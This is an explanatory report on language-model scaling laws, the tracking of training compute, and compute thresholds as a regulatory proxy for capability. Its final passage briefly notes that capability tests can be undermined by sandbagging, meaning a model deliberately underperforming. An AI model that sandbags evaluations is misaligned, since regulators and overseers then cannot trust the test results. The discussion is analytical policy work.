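In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute more of the difference to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI excluded the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into the numbers a model works with. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, these tables hold half the total. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's loss formula to simulate models of the sizes OpenAI had used, and counted their parameters OpenAI's way. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models. From the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with the embeddings excluded.

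The two studies give the counting error different weight partly because they set out to explain different exponents. OpenAI found an exponent of 0.88 before correcting for batch size and 0.73 afterwards. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected result, so they had a larger gap to attribute to training settings. In both accounts, the errors are largest in small models and shrink as models grow. Small models therefore distorted the trend OpenAI measured, and developers then relied on that trend for models over a hundred times larger than any in OpenAI's study.

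The Kaplan formula also predicts loss less accurately than DeepMind's for new combinations of parameters and tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and used them to predict runs with other ratios. On average, the Kaplan formula accounted for 50% of the variation in loss and DeepMind's for 78%.

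### What a replication found wrong, and what survived

The third method in DeepMind's paper, the fitted formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, which the other two methods supported. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced the inconsistency to errors in the fitting.

The team, at Epoch AI, worked from a chart in DeepMind's paper in which each dot was a training run. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 runs this way, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. The new constants were:

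L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit was wrong because DeepMind's program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding also made the published formula less accurate. DeepMind's files contained β = 0.2849, but the paper printed 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens.

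The early stopping also made DeepMind's estimate look more precise than it was. DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about fifty times as wide. They calculated that a range as narrow as DeepMind's would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

The losses worked out above show why the published constants favoured so much text. A fixed compute budget is best split so that α times the parameter term equals β times the text term, because shifting a little compute between parameters and text then leaves the predicted loss unchanged. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for text, which implies that the model was still short of text. The corrected constants give 0.028 for both, which implies that its split was about optimal. They predict losses of 2.00 for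 Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still ahead, but by half as much as the published constants predicted.

The main conclusion therefore still holds. The corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the methods that did not use the formula. Chinchilla's test scores did not depend on the fit. However, the ratio is much less certain for the largest models. For training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the replication is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

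Researchers are still improving the equation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form and tests it on a large published set of training runs. The new form's error was about half that of DeepMind's within the range of the fitted data, and less than half when predicting runs with more tokens. The two forms were about equally accurate for the runs furthest from the fitted data.

### Why developers went past 20 tokens per parameter

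DeepMind's result can explain only a single jump in the ratio of tokens to parameters, from between 1 and 2 to about 20. A developer who follows it after that will increase parameters and tokens together, which is why Erdil calls the change from one scaling law to the other a one-time effect. Tokens kept growing faster than parameters because developers began to account for the cost of inference, or running a finished model for its users.

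Inference takes about 2N operations for each input or output token, where N is the number of parameters, so a smaller model uses less compute on every request. It also needs less memory. According to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024), Meta's stated motive for the LLaMA series was that small models cost less to run. LLaMA-7B, the smallest model of the first series, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 143 tokens per parameter. Its training compute was 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

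The corrected loss formula gives a rough idea of what Meta gained. It predicts a loss of about 2.08 for LLaMA-7B. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 16 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens to reach the same loss.

| | LLaMA-7B | Model of equal predicted loss at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 16 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 320 billion |
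| Training compute | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Inference compute per token | 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP |

LLaMA-7B took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP more to train but saves about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP on every token it handles. The savings match the extra training compute after roughly 700 billion tokens. At a billion tokens a day, this would take about two years, and popular models handle several times that many. These figures are approximate because the constants come from DeepMind's models and text, not Meta's.

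Sardana and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. A developer chooses the quality it wants, expressed as a loss, and estimates how many tokens users will send and receive over the model's lifetime. The method then looks for the combination of parameters and training tokens that reaches the chosen loss with the smallest total of:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (inference tokens)

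The equation has no exact general solution once inference is included, so the researchers solve it numerically. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would reduce total compute by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%. When expected use is low, the best model size and amount of training text stay close to DeepMind's results.

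These percentages use DeepMind's original constants and would change with the corrected ones. The method also requires a developer to predict demand before training. Even without exact constants or an exact forecast, the basic argument for smaller models holds if the model is heavily used and keeps improving with more text.

To check that models keep improving with more text, the researchers trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. For each size, the loss was still falling at the highest ratio they tried, which was 10,000 for the 150-million-parameter model and 1,000 or less for the others. The gains at high ratios were smaller than a formula fitted to runs at ordinary ratios would predict, so extra text continues to help, but each further reduction in loss takes much more of it.

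Erdil attributes the change among leading developers partly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He adds that developers were using large models to teach small ones, a method called distillation, which made the small models more capable for their size. The incentive to keep models small grew further with models that write out long chains of reasoning, which may generate ten tokens for each one the user sees.

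### Ratios in recent open-weight models

Llama 3 70B, from 2024, has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B but was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The additional text accounts for all of the 7.5-fold increase in pre-training compute. The figures below for the 2025 and 2026 models are from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
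|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion active, 400 billion total | 17 trillion | about 1,300 active, 43 total |

Small models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters, partly because a developer often trains several sizes of model on the same text. The ratio is harder to interpret for a mixture-of-experts model such as Trinity Large, because the inactive parameters also affect how much the model can learn, and because DeepMind derived its figure of 20 tokens per parameter from dense models.

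Qwen3-8B's ratio of training tokens to parameters is 225 times the rule of thumb. With the same 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer following the rule would have trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens.

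## How was the growth tracked, and how fast was it?

No public register of large training runs existed in 2022 and 2023, so outsiders measured the growth by collecting what developers published and estimating the rest. Epoch AI did most of this work and now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The rate for 2022 and 2023 alone is much less certain.

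### Which models the database covers

Epoch AI's database began as the data behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues that used compute estimates for 98 notable models released since 2010. By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models. By June 2026, the whole database held 3,545 models, according to the *Inclusion* section of its documentation.

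Under the current rules, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
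- historical importance, or a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as the others

The rules have changed. In its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI required only 1,000 citations and did not list cost as a criterion. The newer cost rule can affect measured growth by tilting the sample towards rising compute, because it includes models because of their compute and its threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. This is one reason to look separately at frontier models, which Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

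Epoch AI describes its database's coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, a period with only 215 entries. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, the database usually records the one that took the most compute.

An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Rahman and colleagues searched more widely for their April 2024 count of models above 10^23 FLOP. They checked Papers With Code, a website that matched research papers with their software, for the leading model on every benchmark with more than 100 entries and for every model with at least a billion parameters. They also checked every model of that size with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. They searched Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for phrases such as "trillion parameter" and read the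 first 100 results. Searches of the academic literature found no large model that the other methods had missed.

### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither the parameters and tokens nor the chips and training time, Epoch AI can estimate compute from the model's test scores:

1. It collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating the scores to training compute.
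3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score and reads off the compute.
4. It combines the results from many benchmarks with anything known about the developer's hardware, and checks whether the answer holds up when it leaves some scores out.

This assumes that the undisclosed model got about as much performance from its compute as the models on the curve. A developer with better methods would reach the same scores with less compute, so the estimate would be too high. To reduce this error for leading models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or more efficient. It also advises researchers to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute relates to performance, because the estimates are derived from performance.

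Estimating training compute from test scores soon became common for closed models. In *Compute-intensive models*, a 2025 copy of the data on models above 10^23 FLOP, the estimates for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all made this way.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's estimates used to come with a stated accuracy of about a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models whose developers had disclosed little. The current margins are wider. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the change to 90% intervals to June 2024. Each record now has one of three labels:

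| Label | 90% interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figures, or only the chips' utilisation is missing |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | Details such as the number format are missing |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Chips and training time are themselves guesses |

The label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and training data, so the compute figure may be better than the label suggests. GPT-4 has the label "Speculative", but its entry in *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval for compute of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, so the interval extends by a factor of about 2.6 downwards and 2.1 upwards. (It includes the EU's threshold of 10^25.)

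Other labels look too confident. The same dataset listed Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP and labeled the estimate "Confident". The estimate drew on the size of xAI's computing cluster and on the company's statements that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much as Grok 2, so it depended partly on the speculative figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI has since listed Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter lower but still well within a factor of three.

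### What Stanford's trackers added

Stanford HAI's annual statistical report, the *AI Index Report 2023*, found that companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three. The 2024 edition added estimates of training costs, which Stanford and Epoch AI calculated by multiplying the chip-hours used by the chips' rental price.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) refined those estimates by counting the depreciation of chips and other hardware during the run, plus electricity. On this measure, the cost of training a frontier model had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Compute grew faster than cost because each dollar bought more compute every year.

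Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models kept a table of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), the datasets behind them and the models derived from them. It also ran a public ranking of language models by test results. Rahman and colleagues searched the table and the ranking for models they had missed.

These projects added information about costs, developers and the links between models, but they did not measure the growth of compute independently. Cottier and colleagues took their compute figures from Epoch AI's database, and Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) charts Epoch AI's data. A growth rate that appears in several publications may therefore come from a single estimate.

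### The 2022 studies of compute, parameters and text

Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.4 a year between 2010 and early 2022, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.3. At that rate, compute doubles about every five and a half months. According to Epoch AI's later summary, they found that compute grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2016, for models that used unusually large amounts for their time.

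Two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, had a large effect on estimates of compute growth. They appeared in 2017 with estimated compute far above any earlier model's, so a trend line that ends with them rises steeply and one that starts near them rises slowly. A 2018 OpenAI analysis, whose data ended with AlphaGo Zero, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months.

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos et al., 2022) found that the parameter counts of language models had grown by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022, or around eighteenfold a year. The rate depends heavily on which models are compared. For example, PaLM (April 2022) had about 1,600 times as many parameters as BERT (October 2018), or growth of around eightfold a year.

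The gap in the paper's title was between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Since 2020 developers had released many language models smaller or larger than this, but few in between. Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations. The first was that models above 20 billion parameters needed different ways of dividing the work among chips, which made medium-sized models poor value. The second was that GPT-3 had been about ten times larger than earlier language models, and developers who wanted to beat it mostly tried still larger ones. The gap soon began to fill with models such as LLaMA-65B, Falcon-40B and Yi-34B, all released in 2023, as one would expect once developers started choosing smaller models and more text.

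The shift to more text raised the question of how much was available. *Will We Run Out of ML Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the growth of the available stock of text. It projected that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* lists the paper among the organization's main forecasting work.

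A 2024 revision moved the first of these dates later. It estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on much more text than the compute-optimal amount. By then there was evidence that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and papers, and that developers could reuse the same text several times. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, equal to about an eighth of the estimated stock.

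The quantities grew by different amounts between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. The figures for Llama come from *Compute-intensive models*.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 405 billion | 1.2 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 15.6 trillion | 2.6 times |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 times |

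Two models cannot establish a trend, but the developers of both published their figures, so the comparison involves no guesses about hidden models.

### What the May 2024 update found

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the compute analysis with more than three times as many estimates. Its main results were:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 |
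| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5–11.8 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier models | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1–7.3 |

(The article's text describes the last interval as 90%, while its summary table describes it as 80%.)

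Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. It found strong evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed in about 2018, but was unsure why. One possibility is that early experiments had used only a small part of the computing power available, so developers could expand them quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The date and size of the slowdown depend on whether the two largest versions of AlphaGo are included. The 4.2 in the table leaves them out, and including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3.

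In a separate analysis, Epoch AI broke down the growth in the leading models' compute since 2018. The number of chips in a training run grew about 1.7 times a year, the length of a run 1.5 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth. For models with all three figures available, multiplying the three gave growth of 4.3 times a year, close to the 4.2 from the compute estimates. Developers cannot make runs 1.5 times longer every year indefinitely, so sustaining the same growth would eventually require the number or speed of chips to grow faster.

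### Why two years of data cannot fix the rate

Epoch AI calculates a growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. The precision of the slope depends on how widely the models scatter around the line, how many models there are and how long a period they cover.

In a table from Epoch AI, the training compute of models from 2022 alone ranges from 1.4 × 10^17 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a span of more than seven orders of magnitude. Growth of four times a year adds only 1.2 orders of magnitude in two years, so a few unusually large or small models near the start or end of such a short period can change the estimated growth rate a great deal.

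If the scatter stays the same and the models are evenly spread over time, the uncertainty in the slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period and to the square root of the number of models. The period from February 2022 to May 2024 is about 6.4 times shorter than the one starting in 2010, which alone should make its interval about 6.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. It also has fewer models, which should widen the interval further. The published interval is about 9.5 times as wide.

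The range of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year means that compute could have grown anywhere from 2.3-fold to about 140-fold over two years. The central estimate of 4.4 times a year fits the longer trend, but the data would also fit a marked slowdown or acceleration. Epoch AI said it could not rule out an acceleration even with the data from 2010 onwards.

Looking only at leading models reduces the scatter but leaves few data points. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, the same method gave growth by a factor of 10.9 a year, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

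Epoch AI also tested its summary by projecting forward from GPT-3. With growth of four times a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used about 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and with growth of five times a year, 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4, which came out that month, is 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test because Epoch AI had already used GPT-4 to calculate the growth rates. Using only data from before GPT-3 would have given rates of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, and projections for the same month between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

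### How catching up inflated the 9.5 figure

The growth rate for all notable language models is about twice as high as most of the others in the table. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to language models' late start. In 2017 they used little compute compared with the largest AI systems. As they became popular, developers quickly increased their compute, and by around 2020 the largest language models were among the largest models of any kind. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier.

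The original transformer (June 2017) took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI. By a rough calculation, compute grew about 42,000-fold in those three years, or 36 times a year, and then 68-fold in the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 4.5 times a year. A single trend line through the whole period from 2017 gives a rate between these two.

When Epoch AI allowed the trend for the top ten language models to change slope, the best fit put the change in June 2020, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth afterwards was 5.0 times a year. The upper end of that estimate is about seven, so growth may still have been somewhat faster than in AI as a whole. Extending the 9.5 figure into the future would assume that catch-up growth could continue after language models had already caught up.

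### Counting the models above 10^23 FLOP

Researchers can also count how many models exceed a fixed amount of compute. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues found above 10^23 FLOP, 21 came out in 2022 and 42 in 2023, so the number of new models doubled in a year.

Their article gives two conflicting figures for 2020, eleven and two. The lower is almost certainly right, because the table from Epoch AI shows only Google's Meena and GPT-3 above the line that year. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), the October edition of the data, counts five models in total by 2020. These would be the two AlphaGo models from 2017, DeepMind's AlphaStar from 2019 (which played the video game StarCraft II), Meena and GPT-3. Eleven may be the running total at the end of 2021, since adding the 21 models of 2022 gives 32, the October edition's total by 2022.

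Later editions changed even the oldest entries. In April 2024, Epoch AI listed both AlphaGo models above 10^23 FLOP, but it has since lowered them to 6.5 × 10^20 and 3.4 × 10^20, more than 150 times lower. Most of their compute was used to simulate the games that produced the training data, so the new figures may exclude that work. The revision probably also explains why Our World in Data's count starts in 2017 in its June 2025 edition but in 2019 in its April 2026 edition.

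The count of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is better evidence of how widely large-scale training had spread than of how fast the largest models were growing. As chips become cheaper, more developers can afford to train at that scale, so the count would keep rising even if the largest training runs stopped growing. The count is also incomplete, because some developers don't disclose enough to confirm whether their models qualify. By October 2024, Epoch AI knew of 127 models that did and suspected another 94.

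### The current estimate and what trackers can no longer see

The current estimate of fivefold growth a year since 2020 matches the 2024 result for top language models, but its interval is only about half as wide on a logarithmic scale. A longer period allows a more precise estimate, though there is little data for the most recent part. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was the one for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025.

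If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may have trained models with that much compute without disclosing enough for an estimate, or the growth of individual runs may have slowed. There is not enough public information to tell which, so the estimate is less certain for the period after mid-2025.

Estimates of the compute used in the final training run also leave out work such as experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues estimated that including this work brings the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. Their evidence came mainly from GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, so the range may not apply to recent models that rely more on reinforcement learning.

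Epoch AI now also uses satellite images and building permits to follow data-centre construction, and it estimates chip sales and how much computing power the leading developers use. These are harder to hide than a training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. These figures help outsiders judge how large a training run could be. But a developer can use the same chips for training, experiments or answering users' requests, and outsiders usually do not know how it divides them.

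## Why was training compute proposed as a proxy for capability, and why not parameter count?

Regulators wanted to identify potentially dangerous models before release, and ideally before training. Nobody can directly measure how much harm an untrained model could do, so regulators needed a proxy that was easy to measure and tended to rise with the danger. Supporters of training compute argued that more compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss goes with broader capability, and that a more capable model could do more harm. The evidence is strong for the link to loss, mixed for the link to capability and thin for the link to harm. Compute still had practical advantages over the alternatives, and parameter count was already becoming misleading.

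### From compute to loss

The scaling laws are the main evidence that compute predicts loss, and GPT-4 put them to an unusually hard test. OpenAI fitted this curve to small models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run. It based the prediction on small models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, so GPT-4 could not simply have memorised the test.

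However, OpenAI trained the small models by the same methods as GPT-4. A developer with better methods or data would have a different curve and could reach the same loss with less compute. A legal threshold applies the same number to every developer, so compute has to predict loss across companies as well as within one. OpenAI's result provides little evidence about whether it does so across companies.

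### From loss to capability

Regulators care about what a model can do, which its loss does not measure directly. OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. Its prediction for the third-easiest group, extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

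The method works only if small models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It therefore cannot forecast abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about in advance.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On these tasks, performance stayed close to chance and then rose well above it:

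| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13-billion-parameter version | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, full size | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

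GPT-3 had failed the word-meaning task, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM succeeded with the same general type of architecture and about eight times the compute.

The compute at which an ability appears also depends on the training method. A model with 40 million parameters, trained with 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP, benefited from fine-tuning that taught it to write out its working when adding eight-digit numbers. Without such fine-tuning, GPT-3 needed about 3,500 times as much compute to add four- and five-digit numbers.

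### Are the jumps real?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a score counting only exact answers can jump while the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens rise smoothly.

Steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden new ability to do arithmetic if a model gets credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose the answer has five digits and the model's errors on them are independent. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit the figure is 17%, at 90% it is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%.

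*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in 19 models. The researchers fitted a trend to the weaker models and used it to predict how well the five best would do at each step of a problem. The predictions held for every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. They suggest that the weaker models' errors had accumulated, so those models rarely reached the last step with the right numbers.

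Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they also found jumps in multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers to hide progress.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) goes further and questions smooth measures such as the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of four options. A model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither model's output depends on the question. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly without the model learning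 the task.

According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the same researchers concluded that abilities appear when the pre-training loss reaches a tipping point, even under continuous measures. If so, loss predicts when an ability will appear better than model size does, which would support using compute. But a regulator still would not know where the next tipping point lies.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that improves smoothly on a finer measure should still count as emergent. Pistillo and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter for regulation, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. They also doubt that researchers can reliably choose a smooth measure in advance and work out what it implies for the outcome they care about.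 Developers may therefore still be surprised by jumps in ability, even if a smooth measure can explain every jump afterwards.

### How well compute predicts test scores

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested the link between compute and capability across developers. It compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. With release date and developer held equal, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69%.

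Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among models from ten major developers. Much of the remaining variation was specific to individual models. Even among one developer's models, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile. This difference is larger than the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds, so compute is a poor way to rank two models unless they used very different amounts of it.

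Compute mattered more for the highest-scoring models. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. These figures give some support to using a compute threshold to catch leading models, but they come from only two models.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 may also be too high. Mertens and colleagues put it at nearly 5,000 times Llama 2's. Llama 2 used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI. An overestimate would exaggerate how much compute contributed to GPT-4.5's score and make the model look inefficient. The study did find GPT-4.5 inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models.

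### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to pose greater risks. Many abilities are useful for both good and harmful purposes, so a model that is better at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. More people also use capable models and rely on them for more important work, which makes any failure more harmful. Pistillo and colleagues add that large models may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for.

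But a better model may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick into misbehaving, and Heim and Koessler say there are no data to show which effect is larger. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse models, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents, none of which can be determined from a training run.

Specialised models are the clearest exception to the idea that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Some of these tools could help design dangerous pathogens as well as drugs, but they would fall below a threshold set for general-purpose models.

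Neither paper measures how harm changes with capability, so this part of the case rests on reasoning rather than data.

### The practical case

The strongest arguments for using compute are administrative. Developers plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, and they can estimate the compute in advance from the architecture and amount of text. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, while training is still under way. Compute is also inexpensive to calculate.

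Outsiders can also check training compute without seeing the model or its training data. Cloud companies already record how many hours customers use their chips, because they bill for that time. Without such records, outside estimates are much less certain, as the wide margins for GPT-4 show. Checking therefore depends on the cooperation of the developer or the chips' owner.

Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million and 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, using a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic. The estimate of $40 million for GPT-4's final run implies about $20 million for each 10^25 FLOP, on older chips. Few small developers could afford 10^25 FLOP at either price, but the threshold protects them less as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite research showing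 that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

A developer that cuts its compute to avoid a threshold will usually end up with a worse model, which makes the threshold hard to evade. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer might still evade it by training several models below the threshold and combining their outputs. They also point out that the industry had no standard way to measure and report compute.

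### Compute against the alternatives

Heim and Koessler ranked compute against ten other measures. The table shows the results for six of the eleven. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for improvements in methods.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Rises with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
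| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Training data (quantity and quality) | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |

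The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they describe as a first pass. Compute is rated only "medium" for tracking risk, lower than capability tests, but it does well on everything else and is available early.

Capability tests can only be run on a trained model, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the results a great deal. Failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A developer could also choose convenient tests or make a model perform badly on purpose, known as sandbagging. A regulator can count the tokens in the training data but has no standard measure of their quality.

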